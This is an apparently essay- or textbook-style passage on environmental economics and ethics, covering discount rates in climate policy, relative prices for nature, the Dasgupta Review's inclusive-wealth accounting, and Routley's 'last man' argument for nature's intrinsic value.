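Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the discount rate in the Stern Review*, took a similar view, complaining that Stern had ignored agent-relative ethics, on which a person's duties depend partly on their relationship to those affected. Parents, for example, may do more for their own children than for strangers. Beckerman and Hepburn trace this tradition back to David Hume and think it probably matches public attitudes across the world. Agent-relative ethics would justify a positive rate of pure time preference.

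But special duties do not justify a constant yearly rate well. Someone alive today may owe more to their grandchildren than to people born in 2200, but has no closer relationship with people born in 2200 than with those born in 2300. A rate based on special duties should therefore fall to almost zero after a few generations. Parfit also objected that special ties can justify helping one's own family or country first, but not seriously harming strangers. Greenhouse gas emissions harm people, so special duties are a weaker reason for discounting here than they would be if the question were only how much to help future people.

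### What economists and philosophers recommend

For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5% and the average was 1.1%. The median for the overall discount rate was 2%, at which the million-dollar loss is worth $138,000. More than 90% of respondents could accept some rate between 1% and 3%, a range that includes Stern's 1.4%. Nordhaus's 5.5% is far above it.

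The same researchers later put similar questions to philosophers. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023) reports the results, which its title summarises. The surveys show that specialists do not divide into two camps around Stern and Nordhaus, but they cannot show which answer is morally correct, and people who publish on discounting may have unusual views about it.

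Martin Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues used the economists' answers to recalculate the best climate policy in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020). Nordhaus had suggested aiming for about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Hänsel's team updated the climate science and damage estimates in his model and found that about three quarters of the experts' views on discounting implied keeping warming to 2°C, and a third implied 1.5°C. Most of these economists' views would therefore support a strict climate target even if only human welfare counted.

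### Rising prices for nature

So far the million-dollar loss could have been a loss of anything. In *Discounting and Relative Prices* (2007), Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner asked what happens if it is a loss of something that does not grow with the economy, such as a coral reef. As people get richer and the reef stays the same size, each part of it becomes more valuable relative to cars or restaurant meals. They showed that its relative price rises each year by approximately

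price growth = (growth of ordinary goods − growth of ecosystem services) / σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily people can replace one thing with another. At σ = 0.5, a 1% rise in the relative price of nature makes people cut their use of nature, relative to other goods, by only 0.5%. The price therefore has to rise by 4% a year before people will settle for 2% less nature each year relative to everything else.

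The next table applies this to a loss 100 years from now that would be worth $1 million at today's prices. It uses Nordhaus's 5.5% discount rate and 2% growth rate, and zero growth for ecosystems.

| Elasticity of substitution | Yearly price growth | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 0% | $4,700 |
| 2 | 1% | $13,000 |
| 1 | 2% | $34,000 |
| 0.5 | 4% | $239,000 |

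With an elasticity of 0.5, Nordhaus's assumptions give almost the same valuation as Stern's $249,000. Economic growth makes future people richer, which reduces the value of a dollar to them, but it also makes the reef scarcer relative to their incomes. At θ = 2 and σ = 0.5 these two effects cancel, so only pure time preference discounts the loss.

Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, added relative prices to Nordhaus's DICE model. They found that this could justify as large an increase in emission cuts as switching to a low discount rate. Part of the effect came from their assumption that climate change harms ecosystems and other things outside the market more than Nordhaus had allowed. They wanted to show that the case for strong action did not depend on Stern's discounting, though they had no serious objection to it.

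More recent work suggests a smaller effect. In *Relative Prices and Climate Policy* (2021), Drupp and Hänsel estimated that allowing for relative prices in DICE raises the calculated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide by more than 50%. Lowering pure time preference by 0.6 percentage points would have about the same effect. This change is substantial, but far smaller than the tenfold gap between Stern and Nordhaus.

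The difference depends largely on the elasticity, which researchers usually infer from surveys. If people would pay twice as much for a wetland when their income doubles, the elasticity is about 1. Drupp and other colleagues pooled several hundred such estimates from around the world and found that willingness to pay rises slightly more slowly than income. On that evidence, a 2% growth gap would raise the price of ecosystem services by somewhat less than 2% a year, and the loss in the table would be worth no more than about $34,000. Freeman and Groom recommend that British officials assume these prices rise at the same rate as income unless they have better evidence.

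Even a rise of 2% a year matters over a century. In *Science* in 2024, Drupp and colleagues argued that governments should increase the value they place on ecosystem services by more than 130%. A simple calculation gives the same figure. At a discount rate of 2%, a constant yearly benefit over 100 years is worth about 43 times the yearly amount. If the benefit also grows by 2% a year, growth cancels discounting and the total is 100 times the yearly amount, which is more than 130% higher. If the continuing loss of species is included, the recommended increase is more than 180%.

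An average elasticity may hide large differences, since people may find a local fishing lake easy to replace but a stable climate impossible. Answers to the surveys may also vary too little with the amount of nature at stake, as they do in surveys on existence value. And the method can only increase a value that people already hold, so a beetle that nobody values today would still be worth nothing in 2126, even with its price rising by 4% a year.

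### Official discount rates in 2026

Governments have to choose a discount rate even though philosophers and economists have not agreed on one. Britain has based its rate on the Ramsey rule since 2003, when it also became the first country to use lower rates for the distant future. From 2008 it published a second set of rates with pure time preference at zero, to match the Stern Review, and told officials to report results under both sets for very long-term projects.

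For their 2026 review, Freeman and Groom kept pure time preference at 0.5%, partly on expert advice, but noted that good evidence about society's preferences is scarce. They raised θ from 1 to 1.25 and lowered expected growth from 2% to 1.5%. They then subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the chance of an economic disaster makes safe future benefits more valuable. This gives 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5%, or about 1.9%. They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with bond yields and other evidence, then added 1 percentage point for the ordinary risks of public projects.

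The new headline rate of 3% took effect with the October budget. According to the University of York, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

Freeman and Groom also want officials to stop calculating results with two rates of pure time preference. For projects that affect later generations, they want officials to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that ministers can discuss fairness openly. They propose a lower initial rate, 1.5%, for projects such as pandemic preparation that bring their largest benefits in disasters. They point out that climate economists have long used the same reasoning to justify cutting emissions, so there is a good case for applying the lower rate to a climate policy that mainly insures against catastrophe.

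American policy has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, cut its main discount rate for regulations to 2%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw that guidance and restore the 2003 version, which uses 3% for regulations that mainly reduce consumption and 7% for those that mainly displace investment, with results reported at both rates. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), a memo by the office's director, restored the 1992 guidance for federal programmes, which also uses 7%. Another Trump order disbanded the group of agencies that had estimated the damage from greenhouse gases.

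These choices change the value of a loss of 1 million, in pounds or dollars, 100 years from now:

| Guidance | Discount rate | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, before the 2026 change | 3.5%, then 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75 | £51,000 |
| Britain, as Freeman and Groom recommend | 3%, then 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75 | £78,000 |
| Britain, as they recommend for disaster protection | 1.5%, then 1% after 30 years and 0.75% after 75 | £339,000 |
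| United States, 2023 guidance | 2% | $138,000 |
| United States, restored in 2025 | 3% | $52,000 |
| United States, restored in 2025 | 7% | $1,200 |

If the loss is ecological and its price rises with income at 1.5% a year, the £78,000 becomes £345,000. For nature, this price adjustment therefore matters much more than the half-point cut in the headline rate.

Officials have been slow to make that adjustment. American guidance recognised in 1996 that growing scarcity could make environmental resources more valuable, and told analysts to change the prices rather than the discount rate. An expert review for the British Treasury reached the same conclusion in 2021, but Freeman and Groom note that no specific changes to environmental prices followed. Some British departments now adjust their prices, and Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to update its central guidance so that the others do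 the same.

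## The Dasgupta Review: can human-centred accounting be repaired?

Officials can correct a discount rate or a price only for the projects they appraise. Farmers, builders and fishermen change the natural world without any appraisal, and GDP, which governments usually use to judge the overall result, leaves out most of the damage. In 2019 the British finance minister, Philip Hammond, asked Partha Dasgupta to review the economics of biodiversity. HM Treasury's *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), better known as the Dasgupta Review, is the fullest attempt so far to protect nature within a human-centred framework. Dasgupta argues that people have mismanaged nature as an asset, partly because their accounts omit it.

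### Inclusive wealth

Natural capital means ecosystems and other natural stocks, counted as assets that yield services to people. Heal (2020), in *The Economic Case for Protecting Biodiversity*, gives the example of Norway's lakes, which drive hydroelectric power stations, and the forests above them, which keep soil from filling the lakes. In *Nature as an Asset*, the Review's first chapter, Dasgupta adds natural capital to produced capital (such as roads, machines and patents) and human capital (health, education and skills). The total is inclusive wealth:

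inclusive wealth = (p₁ × produced capital) + (p₂ × human capital) + (p₃ × natural capital)

Each p is an accounting price, the amount that one more unit of the asset would add to the welfare of present and future people. A lorry's market price may be close to its accounting price, but a wild bee has no market price, so accountants have to estimate its accounting price another way.

Suppose a developer drains a wetland to build a shopping centre worth £50 million. The wetland had prevented £3 million of flood damage a year, and at a 3% discount rate that permanent benefit is worth £3 million divided by 0.03, or £100 million. Inclusive wealth therefore falls by £50 million. GDP rises in the year of construction, because it includes the new building but, being a gross measure, subtracts nothing for assets that wear out or disappear, such as the wetland. It may rise again when builders repair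 flooded houses.

GDP treats fish the same way. If a fleet catches 500,000 tonnes of cod from a stock that grows by 300,000, the whole catch counts as output, although the stock shrinks by 200,000 tonnes. In *Nature's Role in Sustaining Economic Development*, Dasgupta used what he called rough and ready data to estimate that wealth per head fell in South Asia between 1970 and 2000, a period in which GDP per head rose.

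Dasgupta's central theorem is that social well-being rises if and only if inclusive wealth does. This is not very surprising, because inclusive wealth values each asset at its accounting price, which is defined as the asset's contribution to well-being. The theorem is difficult to apply because these prices are hard to find.

### Capital per head, 1992 to 2014

Shunsuke Managi and Pushpam Kumar estimated all three kinds of capital for 140 countries. Dasgupta reports their results in the Review's fourth chapter, *Human Impact on the Biosphere*. Between 1992 and 2014, produced capital per head doubled and human capital per head rose by about 13%, while natural capital per head fell by nearly 40%.

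The 40% fall is a poor guide to biodiversity. Population growth explains part of it, since the total value of natural capital shrank by about a quarter. Managi and Kumar had data only for fossil fuels, minerals, farmland, fisheries, and forests as sources of timber, and they valued these at market prices. Burning coal therefore counts as a loss of nature, but losing every wild pollinator would count only through the price of farmland.

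Whether people became wealthier overall depends on the price assigned to natural capital. The table applies the three percentages to invented starting shares, first without adjustment and then with natural capital priced four times higher.

| Capital per head | 1992 | 2014 | 1992, nature at four times the price | 2014, nature at four times the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
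| Human | 60 | 68 | 60 | 68 |
| Natural | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
| Inclusive wealth | 100 | 120 | 160 | 156 |

People have become 20% wealthier at the lower price and slightly poorer at the higher price, although the forests, schools and roads are the same in both cases.

### The impact inequality

Dasgupta's other main device compares what people take from nature each year with what nature regenerates:

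N × y / α > G(S)

N is population, y is income per head, and α is the efficiency with which people turn nature into income. G(S) is the yearly regeneration of the natural stock S. Demand includes pollution as well as harvests, since both use up nature's capacity. The stock shrinks as long as the left side is larger.

On an imaginary island, 1,000 people each earn £8,000 a year, and every £1,000 of income uses up a tonne of wood. They need 8,000 tonnes a year, but the forest grows by only 5,000, so it loses 3,000 tonnes in the first year. The gap then widens if a smaller forest grows more slowly, as a depleted cod stock does. The islanders could close the initial gap by earning £1,600 from each tonne, or by cutting population or incomes by 37.5%. If incomes keep rising by 2% a year, the income earned from each tonne also has to rise by 2% a year just to stop demand from growing.

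The Review puts global demand at 1.6 times what the biosphere can sustain, which is the source of the popular claim that humanity needs 1.6 Earths. The figure comes from the Global Footprint Network, a research group that converts each demand into the area of land or sea needed to meet it. In 2013 a team led by Linus Blomqvist showed that carbon dioxide accounted for the entire overshoot, because the method converts emissions into the area of forest needed to absorb them. The ratio may therefore be a reasonable warning about the climate, but it is weak evidence about fish stocks or biodiversity.

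Dasgupta used it to show how fast efficiency, α, would have to improve. From 1992 to 2014, α grew by about 3.5% a year. Bringing demand down to supply between 2020 and 2030 would have required 10% a year: 3.4% to offset economic growth, 5.4% to close the gap and 1.2% to make up for nature's continuing decline. Even with no economic growth and almost no further decline, α would have had to grow by 5.5% a year. He calls measuring the whole biosphere as a single stock a "heroic (read impossible!) feat of aggregation" and does not want governments to base policy on it.

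The chapter also reports that, across 136 countries, ecological footprints rise with income but less than proportionately, roughly as income to the power of 0.41. This is difficult for planners who care about equality, because equalising incomes can increase the total footprint. Suppose two equally populous countries have incomes of $10,000 and $90,000 a head. If both had $50,000 instead, the formula implies that their combined footprint would be about 12% larger. Most human-centred welfare functions would favour that redistribution, so the planner would need another way to reduce the pressure on nature.

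Governments make matters worse by paying people to use nature. In *The Economics of Biodiversity*, his speech launching the Review, Dasgupta (2021) put harmful subsidies at $4 trillion to $6 trillion a year, or 5% to 7% of global GDP. A total that large presumably includes pollution that users do not pay for, as well as cash. A fishing ground that is free to enter has a price of zero, and a fuel subsidy in effect makes the price negative. Dasgupta (2026) still argues that the underlying reason people are running down natural capital is that it is underpriced. On his account, most of the damage is also a failure to maximise human welfare.

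### How much biodiversity has disappeared

Biologists have named about 2 million of the world's perhaps 8 to 20 million species. *Human Impact on the Biosphere* puts the current extinction rate at 100 to 1,000 times the average over the past tens of millions of years, and says about 20% of species in well-studied groups could disappear within several decades. Documented extinctions are much rarer. The chapter counts 84 among mammal species since 1500, 32 of them since 1900.

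The larger estimates depend partly on a rule that links species to the area of their habitat:

number of species = constant × area^β

The chapter applies this to the roughly 5,000 bird species of the tropical rainforests and calculates that clearing half of the remaining forest would eventually eliminate about 650 of them. It states that β is 0.25, but that value gives a loss of about 800, while 650 fits a β of 0.2. Field studies of birds, ants and plants have found values from 0.2 to 0.8, and at 0.8 more than 2,000 bird species would be lost. Species would be lost at any of these values, but the number is uncertain.

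Two widely quoted measures give different pictures of wildlife. The Living Planet Index, from the conservation group WWF and the Zoological Society of London, tracks the sizes of thousands of vertebrate populations. Its 2024 edition showed an average fall of 73% between 1970 and 2020. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List sorts species by their risk of extinction, and a little over a quarter of the species assessed so far are classed as threatened.

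The 73% does not mean that 73% of animals have died. It is an average of proportional changes, in which a small population can count as much as a large one. Suppose one frog population falls from 100 to 1 and another grows from 10,000 to 11,000. A simple version of the index multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root:

√(0.01 × 1.1) = 0.105

The index falls by about 90%, although there are 9% more frogs. Brian Leung and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2020 that real collapses in fewer than 3% of the populations they analysed accounted for the whole average decline. Without those populations, the trend was slightly upward.

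The starting date also matters, because the Antarctic blue whale has multiplied since the early 1970s and so raises an index that begins in 1970, although it is still critically endangered on the Red List. A common bird may lower the index by losing half its numbers, but slowly enough to stay off the threatened list. A planner interested in nature's services should usually watch abundance, as the case of India's vultures shows, while an ecocentrist also needs the Red List.

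### Weak and strong sustainability

A country that loses a forest and gains factories of equal accounting value has the same inclusive wealth as before. Weak sustainability is the view that this exchange is acceptable. The OECD describes a similar economic definition of sustainable development, in which human well-being per head does not decline.

The American economist Robert Solow gave the view its theoretical basis in the 1970s. In 1977 John Hartwick added a practical rule, to invest all the profit from using up a natural resource in produced capital. Under certain conditions, following this rule can keep consumption constant for ever. The whale owner who kills his whales and lives off the interest is following a version of it. In a 1991 lecture at Woods Hole, a centre for marine research, Solow said that sustainability does not require people to preserve any particular species of fish,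 because they can eat another. But he accepted that some unique places, such as Yosemite, deserve preservation for their own sake.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, the same measure that determines how quickly nature's relative price rises. Suppose that output comes from machines, M, and nature, R, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 1, one possible formula is

output = M^0.75 × R^0.25

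If nature halves, 26% more machines keep output where it was. If nature halves again, another 26% will do, and so on without end. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, the formula becomes

output = 1 / (0.75/M + 0.25/R)

Offsetting the first halving of nature now takes 50% more machines. After the second halving, R is 0.25 and the term 0.25/R alone equals 1, so no number of machines can restore output to its original level. Hartwick's rule therefore fails.

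The ecological economist Herman Daly thought the second case was closer to reality. Under strong sustainability, people have to maintain natural capital itself, because produced capital mostly complements it. One of Daly's favourite examples was fishing, where the number of fish, not boats, now limits the catch. The cod illustration fits Daly's view, since the open-access fleet has the most boats and the smallest catch. But Solow argued that other products, rather than extra boats, can replace a resource such as cod, as snow crab partly did in Newfoundland.

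Heal's evidence against unlimited substitution is Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in Arizona where eight people tried to live for two years on what they could grow inside. Within eighteen months, oxygen had fallen from 21% of the air to 14%, and all the pollinating insects had died, so the residents pollinated flowers with cotton buds. The experiment is good evidence that people could not then replace the whole biosphere, but it shows little about whether they could manage without one species or one forest. Heal also reports that Californian almond growers rent about a million beehives each spring, nearly half of America's honeybees. The rented bees work as a substitute for now, although diseases threaten them too.

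Many economists take a position in between. They treat most of nature as replaceable, but not critical natural capital, meaning stocks whose services nothing else can provide, such as a stable climate. They think governments must keep these stocks above a physical minimum, measured in tonnes or hectares, whatever their price. Finding that minimum is hard. Canadian scientists had studied northern cod for decades before a single revision cut their estimate of its critical limit by two thirds.

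Dasgupta is closer to Daly than the arithmetic of inclusive wealth suggests. In *Measuring the Wealth of Nations* (2014), he had already distanced himself from the optimistic belief that investment and technology will make up for environmental decline. In the Review he argues that services such as climate regulation, pollination and the decomposition of waste depend on one another, so running down one far enough eventually damages the rest. He concludes that global output cannot grow for ever. Accounting prices can reflect this in principle, because the price of a vital stock should rise steeply as the stock approaches collapse, but Managi and Kumar had to use market prices, which may not move at all.

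### Can anyone find the right prices?

Estimates of nature's value vary widely. Heal cites research in which losing all pollinators would reduce world farm output by $217 billion a year at market prices, but by more than $500 billion when valued at what people would be willing to pay for the missing food. The value of the world's forests as carbon stores depends on the assumed damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. They are worth about $9.5 trillion at $35 a tonne and well over $100 trillion at $600, a figure from more recent research.

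Dasgupta replies that rough figures are far better than leaving nature out, which amounts to pricing it at zero. For individual projects he is often right. The wetland is worth more than the shopping centre if it prevents at least £1.5 million of flood damage a year, so an estimate of £3 million could be wrong by almost half without changing the decision. Errors matter more in national totals. In the table of inclusive wealth, an error in the price of nature turns a gain into a loss.

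Prices also apply only to small changes. In 1997 Robert Costanza and colleagues valued all of the biosphere's services at an average of $33 trillion a year, more than the world's output. Dasgupta calls this "misplaced quantification", because if the biosphere disappeared nobody would be alive to receive the money. He is equally wary of small totals. Pollinators contribute about 0.03% of British GDP, but that does not mean Britain could manage without any. Prices are therefore least reliable for very large losses, where mistakes would harm people most.

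Other critics think that even a correct price would misdescribe nature. Spash and Smith (2021) argue that economic valuation is misguided and has crowded out other approaches, and that no common scale can capture the several ways people value nature. Someone who holds a river sacred may refuse any sum for it, and an accountant who records that refusal as a very high price has misunderstood it. The writer George Monbiot accused the Review of "totalitarian capitalism". In IEMA's *Interview Sir Partha Dasgupta on finding a natural remedy to the destruction*, Dasgupta dismisses this as "armchair sophistry" and tells such critics to ask poor rural households, who live directly off natural capital, whether they know its relative worth to them.

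Dasgupta has a point against Monbiot, since an accounting price is not an offer to sell, and a high one can stop a sale. But his reply does not answer Spash and Smith, because villagers can know exactly how much they depend on a forest and still think that some parts of it should be left out of any calculation.

### Intrinsic worth and the minimum case

Dasgupta writes that biodiversity has intrinsic worth, "perhaps even moral worth", in a passage quoted in Irish Wildlife Trust's *What Value Nature?* In *Nature as an Asset* he calls the human-centred approach "an altogether limited point of view" and acknowledges that many people find it repugnant. But the accounts give biodiversity no price of its own. *Valuing Biodiversity* (Dasgupta, 2024) treats it as a characteristic that makes ecosystems more productive, so the accounts record no loss when a species goes extinct if it contributes nothing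 to production and nobody cares about it.

Dasgupta gives two reasons for this human-centred approach. First, people hold countless different beliefs about nature's own value. Second, if nature deserves protection for people's sake alone, it deserves even more once its own value is counted. Resilience, an environmental website, describes this as arguing the minimum case.

A minimum estimate of something's value can justify protecting it but not destroying it. If the wetland is worth at least £100 million, a planner should refuse a shopping centre worth £50 million, whatever else the wetland may be worth. If a marsh with a useless beetle is worth at least nothing, a planner can't tell from that whether draining it for £10 million would be right, but officials who treat the minimum as the full value will drain it anyway.

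The Review's annex on the blue whale has the same weakness. It uses a model by the economist Michael Spence in which preserving the whales is justified on commercial grounds alone, and Dasgupta adds that existence value and intrinsic worth would strengthen the case. But Clark showed that with slower breeding or a higher discount rate, driving a species to extinction can be more profitable than preserving it, and the commercial argument then gives no reason to protect it.

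Treich (2022), in *The Dasgupta Review and the problem of anthropocentrism*, also objects that counting non-humans does not always strengthen the case for conservation. Wolves may improve an ecosystem and please visitors while making life worse for the elk they hunt. He rejects Dasgupta's first reason because the existence of many rival views is no argument for adopting the human-centred one. Treich would count every animal that can feel, but he concedes that the Review could hardly have included animal welfare because economists had done so little work on it.

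Dasgupta says that his theorem about inclusive wealth holds for any conception of well-being, so a sentientist could use the same accounts with prices that include what each asset contributes to animals' lives. Those prices would be even harder to estimate than the human-centred ones.

### What governments have adopted

In a 2022 afterword to the Review, Dasgupta wrote that governments were putting some of his ideas into practice. He said they accepted others but considered them unworkable for now, and found some too politically sensitive even to acknowledge in public.

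Statisticians have probably gone furthest. In March 2021, a month after the Review appeared, the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a framework for ecosystem accounts that had been in preparation for years. Countries accepted the chapters on the extent and condition of ecosystems as an international standard, but the chapters on money values only as principles and recommendations. Britain's Office for National Statistics now publishes estimates of inclusive wealth and income.

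The commission adopted the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for calculating GDP, in March 2025. Under the previous rules, using up a natural resource did not count as a cost of production. The new rules subtract the value of what is used up from net domestic product, which is GDP less the wearing out of assets. The fleet in our example catches 200,000 tonnes more cod than the stock replaces. If each tonne left in the sea is worth £600, the profit per tonne at the stock with the maximum sustainable yield, the new rules lower net domestic product by £120 million. GDP does not change, so the reform will matter only if ministers and journalists start to quote the net figure. Most countries are unlikely to switch to the new rules before the end of the decade.

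The new deduction covers resources that have an owner and an economic value, such as oil, timber and managed fish stocks. The main accounts would still omit the wetland's flood protection, though the separate ecosystem accounts could include it.

England has gone further than the accounts by setting a physical requirement for developers. Since 2024, most have had to leave habitats at least 10% more valuable to wildlife than before, as measured by a government formula based on each habitat's size, type and condition. A developer may replace one habitat with another, sometimes miles away, but cannot count new buildings as compensation for a lost meadow. This is a limited form of strong sustainability, and it avoids putting a price on the meadow. Its success depends on whether the replacement habitats survive.

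Subsidies have proved harder to change. In the Kunming–Montreal agreement of 2022, governments promised that by 2030 they would cut at least $500 billion a year from subsidies that harm biodiversity. That is about a tenth of Dasgupta's estimate of the total.

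## The last person on Earth: does nature matter when no human is left?

Every human-centred reason for protecting a species depends on somebody who uses it, might use it one day or is glad that it exists. In 1973 the Australian philosopher Richard Routley imagined a world that would soon have no such person. The last man to survive the collapse of civilisation painlessly kills, as far as he can, "every living thing, animal or plant". Routley thought that this would be wrong, and that nobody could explain why within traditional Western ethics.

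The last-person example comes from Richard Routley's six-page paper *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973). At the time, he and his wife Val, also a philosopher, were campaigning to stop the authorities turning Australia's native forests into wood chips (Mathews 2010, *Environmental Philosophy*). They later became known as Richard Sylvan and Val Plumwood.

The last man case removes most of the usual causes of ecological damage. He has no rivals, knows exactly what he is doing and has no later generation to discount. The human-centred welfare function now includes only his own welfare, so if he enjoys killing other living things even slightly, it ranks killing them above leaving the world alone.

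### Routley's argument

Routley's target was a principle that two economists, Barkley and Seckler, had described as the liberal philosophy of the Western world. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, analyses the logic in detail. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. According to Western ethics, people may do whatever they like, provided that they do not harm others or do themselves irreparable harm.
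2. "Others" means other people. The last man has nobody left to harm, and he does himself no irreparable harm.
3. If the principle is true, he may therefore kill everything.
4. But what he does is wrong.
5. The principle is therefore false.
6. It belongs to the core of Western ethics, and an ethic without it would be a different ethic.
7. People therefore need a new ethic, which can condemn the last man on environmental grounds.

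Lamb points out that this shows very little about the new ethic, except that it must reject the principle and offer environmental grounds for judging actions. Summaries of the 1973 paper, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, often describe Routley as inferring that nature has intrinsic value. According to Lamb, Routley first used that idea in 1980, in a much longer paper with Val Routley.

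Other philosophers disagreed about whether the principle is so central to Western ethics. The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott wrote in 1979 that he could not find a major European ethical system that passed Routley's test. In *Why Preserve Species?* (1980), Robert Elliot suggested preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy people's preferences whether or not they live to see the result. If Routley wanted in 1978 for stands of mountain ash to still exist in 2078, his wish would count even after his death, so the wishes of dead conservationists might make the last man's actions wrong. Lamb objects that the answer would then depend on what people had happened to want. If most of them had cared nothing for forests, the last man would have done nothing wrong.

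### The last people, the entrepreneur and the whalers

The last man may seem merely spiteful, so Routley added a case in which the destroyers have better motives. The last people are numerous and know that radiation has made them infertile. They humanely kill all the wild animals, empty the sea of fish, farm all the arable land intensively and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They may do this to meet reasonable needs, or to keep everyone employed and less worried about dying out.

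A human-centred planner would have to approve of much of this, because restraint would benefit nobody. Routley still thought that the last people behaved badly. His verdict is harder to accept here than in the case of the last man, because the last people gain something real. Anyone who condemns them must believe that what they destroy matters more than what they gain.

In another case the last man is an industrialist whose automated factories make cars from recycled materials. He sells each car to an imaginary buyer, then scraps and recycles it, which raises gross world product. Routley remarked that a whole society run this way would not be so different from ours. A defender of human welfare could also object to this production, because the unused cars benefit nobody.

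In Routley's fourth case, which was real, whalers are wiping out the blue whale for its oil and meat. They injure nobody, although many people are outraged and might pay them to stop. The liberal principle permits the hunt because outrage doesn't count as harm. A human-centred objective is less permissive because it includes existence value, and quite small sums per whale could save the species. Routley replied that it would be a happy accident if public demand for living whales exceeded the whalers' demand for dead ones. He thought a whale's survival should not depend on "what humans know or what they see on television".

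He was right that existence value depends on people's tastes and knowledge, but this is a problem only for someone who already thinks whales matter in themselves. The example of the whalers therefore adds little to the case against a human-centred objective, and the argument depends mainly on the imaginary examples.

### Moore's two worlds

Seventy years earlier, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had used a similar example against Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick had written that no one would think it rational to try to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Moore replied in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that he did think it rational. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that no human had ever seen or ever could. One was as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, rivers, trees and sunsets, and the other was "simply one heap of filth". Moore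 still thought it better that the beautiful one should exist, and concluded that beauty has some intrinsic value.

He called this procedure the method of isolation. To find out whether something has intrinsic value, one imagines it existing entirely by itself, where it can be of no use to people, and asks whether its existence would be good.

Moore's example contains no wrongdoer, so bad character can't explain why one world seems better than the other. Its weakness is that readers compare the worlds by picturing them, and so become the spectators Moore meant to exclude.

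Even in 1903, Moore thought unseen beauty had negligible value compared with awareness of beauty. By 1912, it seemed to him that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained both feeling and some other form of consciousness. In 1942, he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having an experience. That would rule out value in a world of unseen mountains, though perhaps not in a world of contented animals. One philosopher's change of mind doesn't refute the intuition, but it does suggest that it is less secure than Moore first thought.

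### Animals, plants and rocks

Routley's last man kills animals as well as plants. Even a painless death can harm an animal, by depriving it of the rest of its life, so a sentientist can condemn him without valuing trees or species. The Routleys recognised a similar problem in 1980, when they said that another of their examples, about a wilderness, would count against supporters of animal liberation only if it was changed to include no sentient creatures.

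*Vain yksi heistä selviytyi* (Kaarlaakso, 2025), a Finnish study of the argument, describes two such examples. In the philosopher Robin Attfield's 1981 version, a nuclear war has killed every other creature that can feel. The last man has a few minutes to live and could cut down the last elm. If he leaves it alone, elms may recover, but no sentient life will ever evolve from them. Attfield thought that felling it would be wrong. In Mary Anne Warren's 1983 version, an escaped virus is about to kill all animals, including people. A second virus in the same laboratory would kill all plants, but only after the last animal had died. If someone released it secretly, nobody would suffer even a guilty conscience. Anyone who still thinks it better to keep the second virus locked up seems to value plants for their own sake.

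The intuition largely disappears for rocks. Attfield also imagined a last man who could destroy all the natural materials from which diamonds form, and saw nothing wrong with this. He concluded that variety in nature has no value in itself. Lamb suspects that even ardent environmentalists would find it odd to give intrinsic value to the molten rock inside the Earth. Some living things don't attract sympathy either. John McCloskey thought it obvious that the tapeworm and the malaria parasite had no value, either in themselves or as a means to anything else.

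Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, applied the same reasoning to art. He suggested that if humanity were certain to perish next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would regret it more if some great works perished too. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. Those who do may be reacting to the destruction of anything fine or complex, in which case their response to the last man example is not specific to nature.

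### Bad character or valuable nature?

In *The last man argument revisited*, Peterson and Sandin (2013) examine whether the wrongness of the last man's act shows that nature has value. As Kaarlaakso explains, they think the argument needs an extra premise that something has value apart from its usefulness if deliberately destroying it is wrong and nothing else explains why. They accept this premise, but suspect there is another reason for condemning the last man. Routley gives him no motive, and readers may be judging his character.

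The last people example partly answers this objection, since the people in it are neither cruel nor reckless. But Peterson and Sandin argue that destroying nature seems less wrong when the destroyer has better motives, when nature will soon perish anyway, or when the destruction happens on a distant planet much like Earth. They regard time and distance as morally irrelevant, so they conclude that an intuition that varies with them is unreliable.

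Peterson and Sandin's criticism is unconvincing about time. If a forest has some value in each year of its existence, destroying it removes far more value when it would have stood for a million years than when it would have burned down next week, so someone who values nature should mind less in the second case. Good motives can also affect how we judge the act without changing nature's value, because the benefits to the last people count for something. The effect of distance is harder to explain. Kaarlaakso adds that in some of Peterson and Sandin's variants the last man has to rescue nature, whereas in Routley's case he only has to leave it alone. According to Kaarlaakso, their criticism would also need wider evidence about how people actually respond.

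The appeal to character is also incomplete. Immanuel Kant objected to cruelty to dogs because it might make people callous towards one another, but the last man has nobody left to be callous to. If his character is bad, it must be for another reason, most obviously that he is indifferent to something valuable. A critic could answer that people learned to condemn such destruction in a world where it nearly always hurts somebody, and that they still condemn it out of habit when they imagine a world where it can't.

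Don Mannison, who called himself a human chauvinist "for the time being", asked what anyone could say to a person who didn't share the intuition. A survey of how many people condemn the last man would not show that they were right. Bryan Norton's convergence hypothesis avoids the dispute because it is about real-world policies.

### Does a wrong act imply intrinsic value?

The last man's destruction of nature could be wrong even if nature had no intrinsic value. It might break a promise to the dead, or a duty that does not depend on the value of what he destroys. Routley himself tentatively suggested in 1973 that the liberal principle might forbid whatever *would* harm other people if they existed. Lamb argues that this merely extends human-centredness to imaginary people, and might oblige the last man to save much less than an ethic based on intrinsic value would. For example, he could still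 kill a beetle that nobody could ever want.

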